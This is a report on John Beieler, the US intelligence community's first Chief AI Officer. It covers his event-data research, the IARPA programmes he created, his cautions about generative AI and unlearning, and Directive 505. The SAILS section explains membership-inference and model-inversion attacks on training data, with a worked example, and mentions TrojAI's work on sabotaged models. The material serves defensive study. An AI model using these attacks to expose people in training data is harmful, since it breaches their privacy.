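# John Beieler on the adoption and governance of AI in US intelligence

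## Beieler's career, from political event data to the first AI chief of US intelligence

John Beieler is a political scientist and machine-learning researcher who in 2024 became the first Chief AI Officer of the US intelligence community, a group of 18 government organisations. He left that September, after about half a year, to run a research laboratory at the University of Maryland. His opinions on AI in intelligence carry weight partly because the job let him see across agencies that outsiders seldom see into. He also knew at first hand how AI systems fail, because he had spent years building software that turns news reports into data about protests, arrests and wars.

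Beieler entered the US intelligence community (IC) as a programme manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). The IC includes the CIA and the National Security Agency, and *IARPA Overview* (Jordan, 2018) lists the Coast Guard, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the departments of State, Energy and the Treasury among its members. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the IC, and describes its core mission as "harmonizing the work of the 18 intelligence agencies". IARPA is ODNI's research funder, and pays universities and companies to attempt projects that may well fail. According to a quarterly report by ODNI (2018), IARPA reviewed four programmes in those three months and declined to renew IBM's contract in one of them, on superconducting computers, because the work had not met its performance objectives.

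### Posts and dates

Beieler earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Louisiana State University, then a master's and a doctorate in the same field from Pennsylvania State University. He told The Washington Times (2024) that econometrics and statistics led him to machine learning, which he applied to protest movements, coups and changes of leadership. He worked as a data scientist at the firm Caerus Associates and as a research scientist at Johns Hopkins University's Human Language Technology Center of Excellence. He joined IARPA in 2017, according to MeriTalk (2024). The main sources for his later posts are his official biography (ARLIS's *John Beieler, PhD*) and a University of Maryland press release, *John Beieler Named Executive Director of UMD's Applied Research Laboratory* (2024). The table lists his posts alongside the two policy documents that matter most for the rest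 of this report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Joins IARPA as a programme manager |
| June or July 2019 | Becomes ODNI's Director of Science and Technology |
| June 2023 | Becomes Assistant Director of National Intelligence |
| 4 April 2024 | Confirms in public that he is the IC's first Chief AI Officer |
| September 2024 | Starts at the University of Maryland |
| 24 October 2024 | President Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 on AI (the 2024 Memorandum) |
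| 17 January 2025 | Signature of Intelligence Community Directive 505, the IC's first common AI policy |

Two of these dates are slightly uncertain. According to the biography, ODNI selected him as director in June 2019, while the university counts his service from July, possibly because he started the month after his selection. The university's release gives 23 September 2024 as his start date at Maryland, but a shorter notice, Maryland Today's *Executive Director Named for Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*, gives 1 September. On either date, he had left ODNI before the 2024 Memorandum and Directive 505. He had worked on a draft of the directive, but others were responsible for carrying it out.

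Beieler's appointment as AI chief became public when he confirmed it in a speech at an event of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an industry and government association, Federal News Network reported. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI's John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role* dates the event to 4 April 2024. By then he was already leading a council of the agencies' AI chiefs, which had met every two weeks for two months. The timing fits a wider push, as the White House budget office had ordered federal agencies a week earlier to appoint chief AI officers within 60 days, according to MeriTalk. Beieler took on the AI post in addition to his work as Assistant Director for science and technology.

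Beieler has left government but still works in government-funded intelligence research, at the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). The Defense Department established ARLIS at the University of Maryland in 2018. It is one of 15 university research centres affiliated with the department and, according to the university, the only one dedicated to intelligence and national security. A month before the university announced his appointment, the department gave ARLIS a contract worth up to $500 million.

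### What event data is

Most of Beieler's published research concerns event data, which are records of who did what to whom and when, extracted from news text. Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "Police in Norland arrested forty striking dockworkers on Tuesday." A human or machine coder reduces it to a source (the Norland police), an action (arrest), a target (the dockworkers) and a date. The coder then assigns the action to a category. Most modern datasets use a scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has 20 broad categories and more than 200 finer ones. In CAMEO, the arrest belongs under "Coerce".

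Many purposes don't require that much detail. A coarser scheme sorts events into four classes, according to whether the act was verbal or material and whether it was conflict or cooperation. The arrest is material conflict. If the police had only threatened the dockworkers, the event would be verbal conflict. A promise to cooperate with them would be verbal cooperation, and a delivery of food to the picket line would be material cooperation. In *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, Beieler (2016) justified using the four classes by citing earlier work by Philip Schrodt, the political scientist behind much of the field's software. Schrodt had found them sufficient for accurate forecasts.

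### Protest maps and Afghan forecasts

Beieler first drew public attention in 2013, as a doctoral student, with an animated world map of protests since 1979. He used data from GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), a huge machine-coded collection. Beieler explained to Penn State that Wichita, Kansas, appeared to have constant protests because GDELT placed any American protest without a named city at the geographic centre of the country.

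On his student blog, Beieler called GDELT "messy and noisy" and said that it probably contained many false positives (events that never happened). He cautioned against reading the map's increasing brightness over the decades as a rise in protest, because the number of events of every type in GDELT grows exponentially over time, which he attributed to changes in reporting and the digital recording of news stories. In his preliminary work, protests as a share of all events stayed roughly constant. The protest category was also broader than viewers might assume, and included a Russian government complaint about American policy. In another post, he criticized terrorism researchers for claiming predictive power for models they had never tested on data outside the original sample, and he ran some of those tests himself.

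Beieler's early work also included forecasting. He told The Washington Times that machine learning had helped him forecast violence in Afghanistan down to the province level. It is hard to establish how much of that forecasting was his own. In 2013, The New Republic credited a statistical model and a map of Afghan conflict jointly to Joshua Stevens, Jay Yonamine and Beieler, but Penn State attributed the forecasts for Afghan districts to Yonamine's doctoral dissertation of that year.

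Yonamine's method predicted a place's violence in the next month purely from its past record of violence. *Lesson (un)replicated* (Libel 2022) credits him with showing that such local forecasts were feasible, but adds that he released no code and that nobody had tried to replicate the study in the nine years since. The underlying data also had the weakness that Beieler had described. In GDELT, 92 per cent of Afghanistan's recorded material conflicts came after the American invasion of October 2001, and some unknown part of that share must reflect the arrival of reporters rather than an increase in fighting.

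### Phoenix and the cost of dictionaries

Beieler next built Phoenix, a cleaner dataset with coding software that anyone could inspect. He worked with the Open Event Data Alliance, a group of academic and private-sector developers. Parus Analytics' *PETRARCH* (2014), a history of the software, credits him with much of the work on the near-real-time pipeline and Andy Halterman with substantial work on its dictionaries.

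*Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (Beieler 2016) describes the pipeline's three main stages in detail. A scraper visited 450 English-language news sites every hour. A parser from Stanford University then analyzed the grammar of each sentence. Finally, a program called PETRARCH looked up the noun phrases in a dictionary of political actors and the verb phrases in a dictionary of actions, and recorded an event when it found a match. The pipeline produced about 2,200 events a day at almost no marginal cost.

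The system's weak point was its dictionaries. While Beieler was developing it, the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL) became a major force in the Middle East, but no event-data project had ISIL in its dictionaries. When the developers added the group and its leaders, the number of events coded in the affected countries nearly doubled. The software had been missing close to half of the events it could have recorded in the middle of a war, and nothing in its output would have revealed the gap. To fix this, someone had to notice the new actor and write a code for it, tedious work that Beieler said held little appeal for funders.

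He also compared Phoenix with ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a dataset that began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The correlation between their daily event totals was 0.31, or 0.49 once he dropped the days on which Phoenix recorded fewer than 1,000 events. Citing similar broad trends as well as these correlations, Beieler concluded that the statistical signal in the two was "not largely different". That seems generous for correlations of this size. He acknowledged a deeper problem, which was that he had no hand-checked record of real events to score either dataset against. IARPA had paid for one, but it was not public.

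After Beieler's involvement ended, the Cline Center at the University of Illinois ran PETRARCH2, the second version of the coder, on nearly 14 million news stories and published data on around 5 million events from 1945 to 2015.

### The 2016 experiment with neural networks

*Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, which Beieler presented at a workshop in Austin in November 2016, was an attempt to do without the dictionaries. He objected that human coders had needed about two decades to write them, which made moving to a new set of categories very laborious, and that all the available event datasets covered only English text. If a phrase was missing from the dictionaries, the program would record no event, however much the grammar software improved.

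He instead tried convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters along a text and learn from examples which short patterns go with which class. He built a word-based network, which received each word as a list of numbers that captured some of its meaning, and a character-based network, which received the text letter by letter, with no division into words. Each network assigned sentences to one of the four classes. He trained and tested them on 49,296 English sentences, 11,466 Arabic sentences, and 3,931 sentences machine-translated from Arabic into English. The accuracies were as follows.

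| Input | Word-based network | Character-based network |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Arabic, machine-translated into English | 0.60 | not reported |

The word-based network's accuracy of 0.25 in Arabic was no better than random guessing among four classes. Beieler suspected the problem was how the software split the text into words, which is difficult because Arabic can combine articles, prepositions and pronouns with other words in a single written form. The character-based network avoided this problem by working letter by letter. It did almost as well in Arabic as in English with less than a quarter as many examples, and much better than the approach that relied on translation. This was the attractive part of the result for an organisation that has to read the news in many languages.

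However, these scores measure agreement with PETRARCH2, the older program Beieler used to label the tens of thousands of sentences he needed. An accuracy of 0.94 means that the network picked the same class as PETRARCH2 for 94 sentences in 100, and the paper contains no comparison with human judgement. Parus Analytics gives the word "attack", which can mean an assault or a speech, as a typical source of error for coders of this type. A network that repeated PETRARCH2's mistake on such a sentence would have been marked correct. The Arabic labels were even less direct, because Beieler copied each one from the matching English sentence in a collection of parallel texts.

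The task was also easier than real event coding. The networks had to assign every sentence to one of four classes, with no option for sentences that report no political event, which are common in newspapers. They also did not identify the source and target of each event. Beieler acknowledged that his method did not yet handle actors and that a working system was some way off. The experiment supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that a network can learn to imitate a dictionary-based coder, and can do so even in a language for which no dictionary exists.

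### BETTER, the programme he created at IARPA

At IARPA, Beieler could put the same problem to much larger teams. According to his biography, he created two programmes there: SAILS, on the security of machine-learning models, and BETTER, which IARPA's leadership approved in the last quarter of 2017. He was the point of contact for BETTER's call for proposals, IARPA's *Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval (BETTER)* (2018), which called for systems that extract events across several languages in the form "who-did-what-to-whom-when-where", the old definition of event data with a place added.

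Beieler did not stay to run BETTER, and by its public launch he was ODNI's science and technology director. ODNI's *IARPA Launches "BETTER" Program to Improve Information Extraction for Analysts* (2019) announced the launch that November, with Carl Rubino speaking as programme manager. Beieler deserves some credit for the design, but credit for the results belongs to Rubino, his colleagues and the research teams.

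The aim was to help English-speaking analysts work through large numbers of documents in other languages. Rubino compared the intended product to a cross-language document recommender. An analyst would show the system what was of interest, and the system would find events of that kind in foreign text and rank the documents accordingly. IARPA's *BETTER* lists a running time of 42 months, from 1 October 2019 to 31 March 2023, and four lead contractors: Raytheon BBN, Brown University, Johns Hopkins and the University of Southern California.

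Teams received training examples only in English, and IARPA tested their systems on Arabic, Farsi, Russian, Chinese and Korean. IARPA also barred the teams from using foreign-language experts, except in the part of the evaluation where a human user gave the system feedback. Such rules are meant to produce systems that can be used quickly in a new language. If a disease breaks out somewhere unexpected, nobody has time to hire speakers of the local language and have them label thousands of sentences.

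The extraction tasks had three levels of difficulty. In the Abstract task, a system marked every phrase that described an action, along with who did it and who it was done to. The Basic task added the type of event. *Granting GPT-4 License and Opportunity* (2024) lists a final total of 114 types under 12 topics, from crime to finance, with 732 English news stories as annotated examples. The Granular task required a system to fill in a detailed template for a complex event, such as an epidemic or a corruption case, using facts from throughout a long document.

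The University of Southern California team published some of its scores in *Massively Multi-Lingual Event Understanding* (Jenkins, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). The team started with a language model that other researchers had trained on text in 100 languages, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar internal representations in any language. They then trained it to find events in English and applied it unchanged to other languages. On the Basic task, their system scored 64.2 out of 100 in English and 52.5 in Arabic for finding and classifying the words that name an event. With a later set of event types, it scored 64.6 in English and 54.3 in Farsi.

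The system was less reliable at identifying the participants in an event. On the Abstract task, the score for who did what to whom fell from 69.8 in English to about 45 in Arabic, Farsi and Korean, although on the Basic task Farsi kept 89 per cent of the English score. Jenkins and colleagues warn against close comparison between languages, because one set of documents may be harder than another. Still, an analyst would have a lot to check, because the system detects an arrest fairly well but is much less reliable about who arrested whom.

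These numbers are lower than those in Beieler's 2016 paper but more meaningful, because the task was harder and the answer key did not come from an older event coder. *IARPA BETTER (Better Extraction from Text Towards Enhanced Retrieval)*, the catalogue entry for the data at the US standards institute NIST, credits the annotations to the research organisation MITRE and to ARLIS, the laboratory that Beieler now leads. As in the days of the protest map, the software is limited to extracting what news reports assert, whether or not it is true. Jenkins and colleagues caution that a person who repeatedly appears as the agent of a "Corruption" event is not necessarily corrupt.

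BETTER's most durable product may be its test data. Rubino and McKinnon (2022), in *The IARPA BETTER Program Abstract Task*, presented the first public sets, and Soboroff (2023), in *The BETTER Cross-Language Information Retrieval Datasets*, described the collections for testing search, which are free for researchers to use. Researchers have since used the data to test large language models. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* (2026) used the Granular documents to test how well these models fill in event templates without training examples, and rated the documents much more complex than the field's classic benchmark, a set of 1,700 news articles from 1992.

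## Beieler on generative AI: data that cannot be removed, weak tests and the pace of deployment

Beieler's main public argument for adopting generative AI slowly starts from the fact that a trained model has no separate record of each piece of data that someone could delete. The event datasets he built as a researcher contained plenty of errors, but anyone who found a false protest in one could delete the row. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Each document slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and no identifiable group of those numbers holds one person's address.

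Beieler discussed the risk of deploying generative AI quickly in an interview for *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), an Associated Press article from May 2024. The article reports that officials worry a model may contain personal data that intelligence officers have no right to see, especially data about "U.S. persons", the citizens and others whom US law protects from intelligence collection. It does not quote Beieler on that worry, but he did say that nobody who trains language models could delete one piece of information from them with "a robust empirical guarantee of that forgetting". An agency that deployed a model quickly might therefore find out two or three years later that the model contained unwanted information or had "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate".

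A model can behave badly even if every document in its training data was lawful, so a perfect method of deletion would remove unwanted information but not resolve Beieler's worry about unwanted behaviour. That problem calls for better testing, which he discussed in a second interview two months later.

### SAILS and attacks on training data

Beieler had been thinking about leaks of training data since his time at IARPA, where he created the programme SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems). IARPA released a draft call for proposals in December 2018, and Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* reproduces part of it. IARPA wanted models that would stay accurate and fast without revealing sensitive training data under attack.

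The call named two attacks of particular interest. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct some of its training data, such as a recognisable feature of a face from a facial identification system. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to learn whether a given person's data was in the training set. According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019), SAILS was to cover text, face and voice models, and to consider attackers with full knowledge of a model as well as those with very little.

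Membership inference can do harm even though the attacker learns only whether a particular record was in the training data. If an agency trained its model on the travel records of suspected smugglers, a smuggler could use the attack to learn that the agency has been watching him.

The attack works because models tend to be overconfident about examples they have already seen, as *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) explains. In an invented example, an agency trains a model on the records of 1,000 suspects to guess which smuggling network a courier works for. The model is at least 95 per cent confident about 800 of those records, but about only 300 of 1,000 similar records it has never seen. An attacker submits one courier's record and gets an answer with 98 per cent confidence. If the courier had a 50 per cent chance of being in the training set, that answer raises the probability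 to 800/1,100, or about 73 per cent. If only one courier in 100 was in the training set, the probability rises from 1 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

The attack is weak on average, but it can still expose some people if the attacker sets a higher confidence threshold. Suppose the model is more than 99.9 per cent confident about 100 of the training records and only one of the unseen ones. A courier whose record exceeds that threshold was almost certainly in the training set if the starting odds were even, and has about a 50 per cent chance of having been in it if they were one in 100. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* proposes a defence of the general kind that SAILS sought. It trains the model to be less confident about its training examples while keeping its predictions accurate.

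It is unclear whether SAILS ever ran. IARPA planned a 24-month programme with four six-month rounds of competition, starting in November 2019. MeriTalk's *IARPA Sets Proposers Day Session for Two AI Related Programs* reported that it also scheduled a meeting for potential bidders on SAILS and TrojAI, a programme on sabotaged AI models. The university's biography of Beieler credits him with the "successful creation" of SAILS but lists no results, and there seem to be no published contractors, awards or findings. By contrast, IARPA posted the TrojAI teams' results on a public leaderboard. Beieler had moved to ODNI before SAILS was due to start, so other people would have run the research.

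IARPA returned to the subject with BENGAL, a programme on language models. McKinnon (2023), in *BENGAL Program Overview*, told potential bidders that "vulnerabilities and threats prevent safe adoption of the technology". Membership inference, one of the attacks SAILS covered, is still listed as a threat to both predictive and generative AI in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the standards institute NIST.

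It is easy to overrate such an attack on a language model. UVA Security Research Group's *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* warns that a fair test needs training texts and unseen texts of the same kind. If all the training texts dated from 2022 and all the others from 2024, an attack could score well just by telling the dates apart. This also makes deletion harder to verify, because one natural way to check whether a model has forgotten a document is to run a membership attack.

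### Can a trained model forget?

Researchers call the removal of particular training data from a finished model "unlearning". *Position* (2026), a paper which argues that people overuse the term, defines it by comparison with the model that would have resulted from training on only the remaining data.

Exact unlearning fully meets that standard because nobody could distinguish its result from a model retrained without F. The obvious method is to retrain, but that takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. SISA, a less demanding method, splits the training data into separate parts and trains a component on each. With 20 equal parts, a deletion would mean retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Even so, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

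Approximate unlearning alters the finished model instead. A common technique is gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse on the unwanted text to make it less likely to produce that text. Developers usually add some ordinary training to protect the model's other abilities. Researchers tried approximate methods on the Harry Potter books, but later analysis found remaining traces, according to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026). Such methods take little compute, but *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that they do not guarantee removal and often make the model worse overall.

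Some approximate methods do come with a mathematical guarantee. Write U for the model after unlearning and R for the model retrained without F. Both are partly random, because training is. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no test can be more than about 11 per cent likelier to give a particular result on U than on R. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) points out that this limits how much influence could remain without showing that the influence is gone. The guarantee also has a price, typically random noise added to the model. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) found that the noise needed for the same certificate varied by about a factor of ten from one deleted item to another.

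A filter on the model's output is much simpler. It blocks an answer that contains, say, a protected person's address, without changing the model's parameters. *Position* accepts that changing a model's output can be useful but says this is not unlearning. At an intelligence agency, a filter might stop most officers from seeing data they have no right to see, but the agency would still possess the data, and anyone who got around the filter could reach it.

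Taken literally, Beieler's claim was too strong even in 2024, since a developer can always retrain a model without the offending item. It still looks right as a practical statement about large models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from January, lists guarantees of forgetting among the field's persistent challenges, and in July *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still called exact unlearning infeasible for large-scale language models. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which covers "state-exact" deletion in models with billions of parameters, may be an exception. An agency that buys a finished commercial model would probably need its supplier's help to use any exact method, because the supplier has the training data.

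A name deleted from a model might also survive outside it, such as in an AI agent's notes. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed systems in which models search documents, keep memories, use tools and interact with other AI agents. They concluded that testing the model alone cannot show that data has been removed across all this external material and later updates.

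An agency may do better to keep sensitive records out of training altogether. It can store them in an ordinary database and let the model look them up when an analyst asks a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Officials can then delete a record or restrict access to it in the usual way, provided they also track any copies. GovCIO Media's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is building a platform that combines language models with retrieval and older datasets. However, retrieval does not remove personal data that a supplier has already trained into the model. Agencies also still need a policy on models trained on secrets, and Directive 505 later included a rule on classifying models that may reveal them.

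### No consistent way to measure models

In his July 2024 interview with The Washington Times, Beieler said there was no "really good, consistent way" to compare how well models did on different kinds of task. Some models, he said, were good at coding but struggled to answer questions, and others were the opposite. He wanted a "much more robust" research effort to characterise models, so the IC could better understand which to deploy, pursue or fine-tune (train further for a particular purpose).

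The newspaper illustrated the point with OpenAI's figures. GPT-4 scored in the 88th percentile on the law school admissions test, up from the 40th for its predecessor, but the two models did about equally well on the writing section of a general test for graduate schools. A buyer who knew only the first result would have expected much more improvement on the writing section.

The variety of intelligence work makes testing harder. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had asked companies for a new type of generative model that could extract precise locations from images. Its director of innovation, Mark Munsell, told Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography". A law exam would not test for that, and a map-reading test would be of little use to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

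Beieler also said that the IC was paying close attention to hallucination, models' tendency to generate false answers. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised people to treat generative AI as a "crazy, drunk friend" who can be insightful but also makes things up. He said that analysts had to be able to mark "with absolute certainty" where information came from. Citations help only if somebody checks them, which is one reason to train analysts in how the tools fail.

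Beieler said in the interview that AI seemed to have "blown past things like the Turing Test quietly". In that test, proposed by the computer scientist Alan Turing, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Beieler observed that systems had crossed what was once the bar for sentient AI, but he did not think anyone believed that computers were sentient. He had not given the question much thought and had seen no evidence that the field was heading towards sentience. The Washington Times presented the interview as a call for a better way to tell humans from machines, which goes further than his quoted remarks. His remark about the Turing Test makes most sense as another complaint about measurement: models had passed a famous test, but people had learned little from the result about what they wanted to know.

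Beieler said that the IC saw advances in AI as more of an opportunity than a threat. He also described the IC as "a little bit paranoid by nature" and said that it was examining how adversaries were exploring ways to combine AI with biotechnology and agriculture.

### "No one is close" to general intelligence

Beieler told The Washington Times that no one was close to producing artificial general intelligence, which the newspaper described as AI that can perform tasks and comprehend as well as humans. He added that it was hard even to measure whether anyone could produce it.

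A later test is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

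If Beieler meant that the systems of July 2024 were far from human ability, the index supports him, since more than a year later the best agent still failed on 39 projects out of 40. If he meant that general intelligence was a long time away, his view looks much weaker now, because little more than two years after the interview an AI could match professionals on about two-fifths of the projects. It still fell short on the majority, so the index does not show that general intelligence has arrived. But an agency that had planned its staffing and security in 2024 assuming slow progress would have had to discard its plan.

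The index also partly provides the kind of measurement Beieler wanted, because it tests whole jobs instead of exam questions. But its projects are commercial freelance work, which does not usually involve the deliberate deception that intelligence analysts face from foreign governments.

### Too eager or too slow

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, thought that generative AI would fail when faced with deception. He compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which an opponent steals some of your pieces and slips in others from a different puzzle. According to Bajak, Brown believed that agencies would invite disaster if they adopted the technology too swiftly or completely because, in his view, models only predict and do not reason. That description looks outdated given what models can now do. The jigsaw objection doesn't depend on it, since even an excellent reasoner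 can go wrong when an enemy has planted evidence.

William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, worried about abuse as well as error. He warned that careless adoption of AI could lead to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths, and compared AI to many earlier "miracle weapons" that had fallen short, from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to the Star Wars missile defence programme. Beieler wanted agencies to know what a model would do before they deployed it, but this addresses only part of Hartung's concern, because agencies could still use a model that works as expected for an unlawful purpose.

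Other critics thought the agencies were moving too slowly. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, and an Australian partner institute, drew on workshops in Washington and Canberra. It found that managers of analysts in both countries had banned generative AI, severely limited it, or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. SCSP called concerns about the technology's limitations "well-founded at present", but urged managers to stop concentrating on what the tools could do today and make "reasoned bets" on what they would do in three to five years. Scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that this was good advice about the speed of progress.

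Delaying the use of AI had drawbacks even with the tools available in 2019. That year the DIA ran Sable Spear, an operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking in which a contractor, Rhombus Power, used AI to search mostly internet and dark-web data. According to Bajak, the operation found twice as many companies and 400 per cent more people in illegal or suspicious trade than human analysts had found alone, and generative AI wrote summaries of the evidence. Because the data was unclassified, the operation avoided some of the problems that troubled Beieler.

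By 2026 the CIA's leaders were speaking in a very different tone from Beieler's. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (CIA, 2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said that no approach was risk-free and that "We have to move fast."

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agency can undo a mistake. Ratcliffe's approach relies on this being possible, and it often is, because an agency can replace a bad model. The CIA was already trying all the major models in 2024 without committing to any. Beieler's warning matters most when replacement is expensive or comes too late, for instance if an agency has fine-tuned a model on data it should not have used, or if analysts have relied on a model's errors in reports that policymakers have already read.

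### How many analysts use it

The best public estimate of how many analysts use generative AI dates from Beieler's time in office. In May 2024, Bajak reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool. Osiris writes annotated summaries of unclassified and publicly or commercially available material and answers follow-up questions. Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

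There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but officials describe AI moving into core intelligence work. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The "coworkers", still planned for the coming years, would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose and check drafts against the agency's professional standards, and officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the NSA also spoke mainly of the future in September, when its cybersecurity chief said that tasks that take days or weeks would become "much faster".

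The Pentagon's number is much bigger. Its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That figure covers the whole department, and most of its staff are not intelligence analysts. Kinney, an official at the DIA, which is part of the same department, told GovCIO Media that the difficulty of knowing how a model reached its conclusions had "held us back" from certain capabilities.

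## The common AI rules for 18 agencies: what Beieler helped to draft and what was signed

The US intelligence agencies have had shared ethics principles for AI since 2020, but until January 2025 they had no common rules on how to test a model or who could approve its use. Agencies were supposed to "respect the law and act with integrity" and to be "transparent and accountable", which gave an officer deploying a model little guidance on which tests to run. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agencies had set their own rules in the meantime, so one agency could not assume that another had checked its software to the same standard.

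A law that President Biden signed in December 2023 (50 U.S.C. 3334m) gave the Director of National Intelligence one year from 22 December to establish common AI policies. According to the text on Congress.wiki, these had to include minimum guidelines for evaluating models. Congress's suggestions included conditions for retraining or retiring a model, performance objectives that agencies could enforce in contracts, and tests of whether an attacker could corrupt a model or breach its privacy. Agencies would also have to track which other systems depended on a model, since retraining it could disrupt them. The law's stated aim was to speed up the adoption of AI, so Congress evidently did not expect common rules to slow it down.

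### The council and the draft

The council of agency AI chiefs that Beieler led handled much of the preparation. It reported directly to Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, according to Federal News Network. Beieler told The Washington Times that the group drafting the rules had grown out of a gathering of the agencies' machine-learning professionals more than five years earlier. By 2024 he thought the work needed lawyers, purchasing specialists and policy staff as well as data scientists.

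Beieler described the draft in public at least twice. At an AI exhibition in Washington on 8 May 2024, he said the directive would start at a "very high level". ODNI didn't want to be "dictatorial", he said, because "we're still figuring a lot of this stuff out." He gave no deadline, and said the White House, Congress and each agency were contributing.

By August, Beieler was more specific. The directive would tell agencies to have robust testing and documentation, and standards for protecting civil liberties and privacy, and it would cover the monitoring of models after deployment. The presidential election was three months away, and Beieler said the rules were meant to last whoever won, because they were good practice for intelligence agencies under any administration.

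Haines signed Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, almost four weeks after the deadline in the law and three days before President Trump took office. Beieler had left ODNI about four months earlier. How much he contributed to the wording is not public, and it may have been little even while he was there. DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy* quotes Michaela Mesquite, then acting head of ODNI's AI oversight group, who said that a separate policy team wrote such documents in its own "black box", while her group supplied expertise and ideas. She also said that a directive had to come first because the more detailed standards and guidance all depend on it.

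### How the directive would apply to one model

Suppose an agency buys a commercial language model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 of its own reports. It wants the model to write daily summaries of new reports for its analysts and for a second agency. Directive 505 exempts tests the agency runs to decide whether to buy the product, but applies once the agency starts using the model. The steps below follow the directive's amended text, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

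The agency must first check its training data, because it may fine-tune only on synthetic data or on data it has lawfully obtained and is lawfully using. The directive's examples of relevant laws and policies include the Privacy Act, intellectual property law and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection. If any of the 50,000 reports contain US person information, the agency must also follow guidance from the IC Chief AI Officer.

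The agency did not choose the supplier's original training data and probably cannot inspect it. The directive leaves this data to further guidance as well. In November 2024, ODNI had issued interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that buyers adapt. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), this guidance was the first document to apply Executive Order 12333 to such models. Feldman asks how rules written for databases can govern systems that do not work like databases. The same difficulty led Beieler to warn about data nobody can delete. A summary in AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) lists lawful acquisition, safeguards for US person information and regular reviews among the guidance's requirements.

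Next, the agency has to approve the model for this use. A model that summarises reports well might be a poor choice for deciding whose travel records to search. The directive requires an evaluation of each proposal to use or reuse a system. The agency must also carry out an impact assessment, following guidance from ODNI's civil liberties officer, and consult its own senior privacy official about safeguards.

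The model then needs an entry in a registry that the IC Chief AI Officer designates for the whole community. Staff at other agencies can search the registry, subject to legal and policy limits, and might find a summariser they can reuse instead of paying for another one. Agencies can use separate registries for models too sensitive for general discovery.

After deployment, the agency has to keep testing the model for unexpected changes in performance. For example, if officers start filing reports in a new format and the model begins to leave out names, these tests should catch the omission. The agency can test continuously or at whatever interval it considers necessary, and it must also audit the model periodically. Staff who want to attack the model as part of a test need prior approval from the agency's chief AI officer.

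Suppose the supplier now offers a new version that would make the summaries unusable in the second agency's software. If the change could seriously harm the second agency's work, the first agency must give the IC Chief AI Officer at least 30 days' notice, and the officer may pass the notice on to the council. The directive only encourages the two agencies to talk beforehand. If the first agency doesn't expect a change, it must report it as soon as practicable.

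An agency must tell readers when AI wrote or substantially influenced a summary, for instance with a watermark. It can omit the label for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. An analyst who doubts a summary must be able to challenge it and, when appropriate, reject or replace it. The analyst remains accountable for any conclusion based on it.

### How secret is a summary?

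The most distinctive rule in Directive 505 covers models that have been exposed to classified data. If an agency fine-tunes a model on 49,990 Secret reports and ten Top Secret ones, for example, its chief AI officer has to decide whether the model has a "reasonable potential to reveal or recreate" the classified data in those reports.

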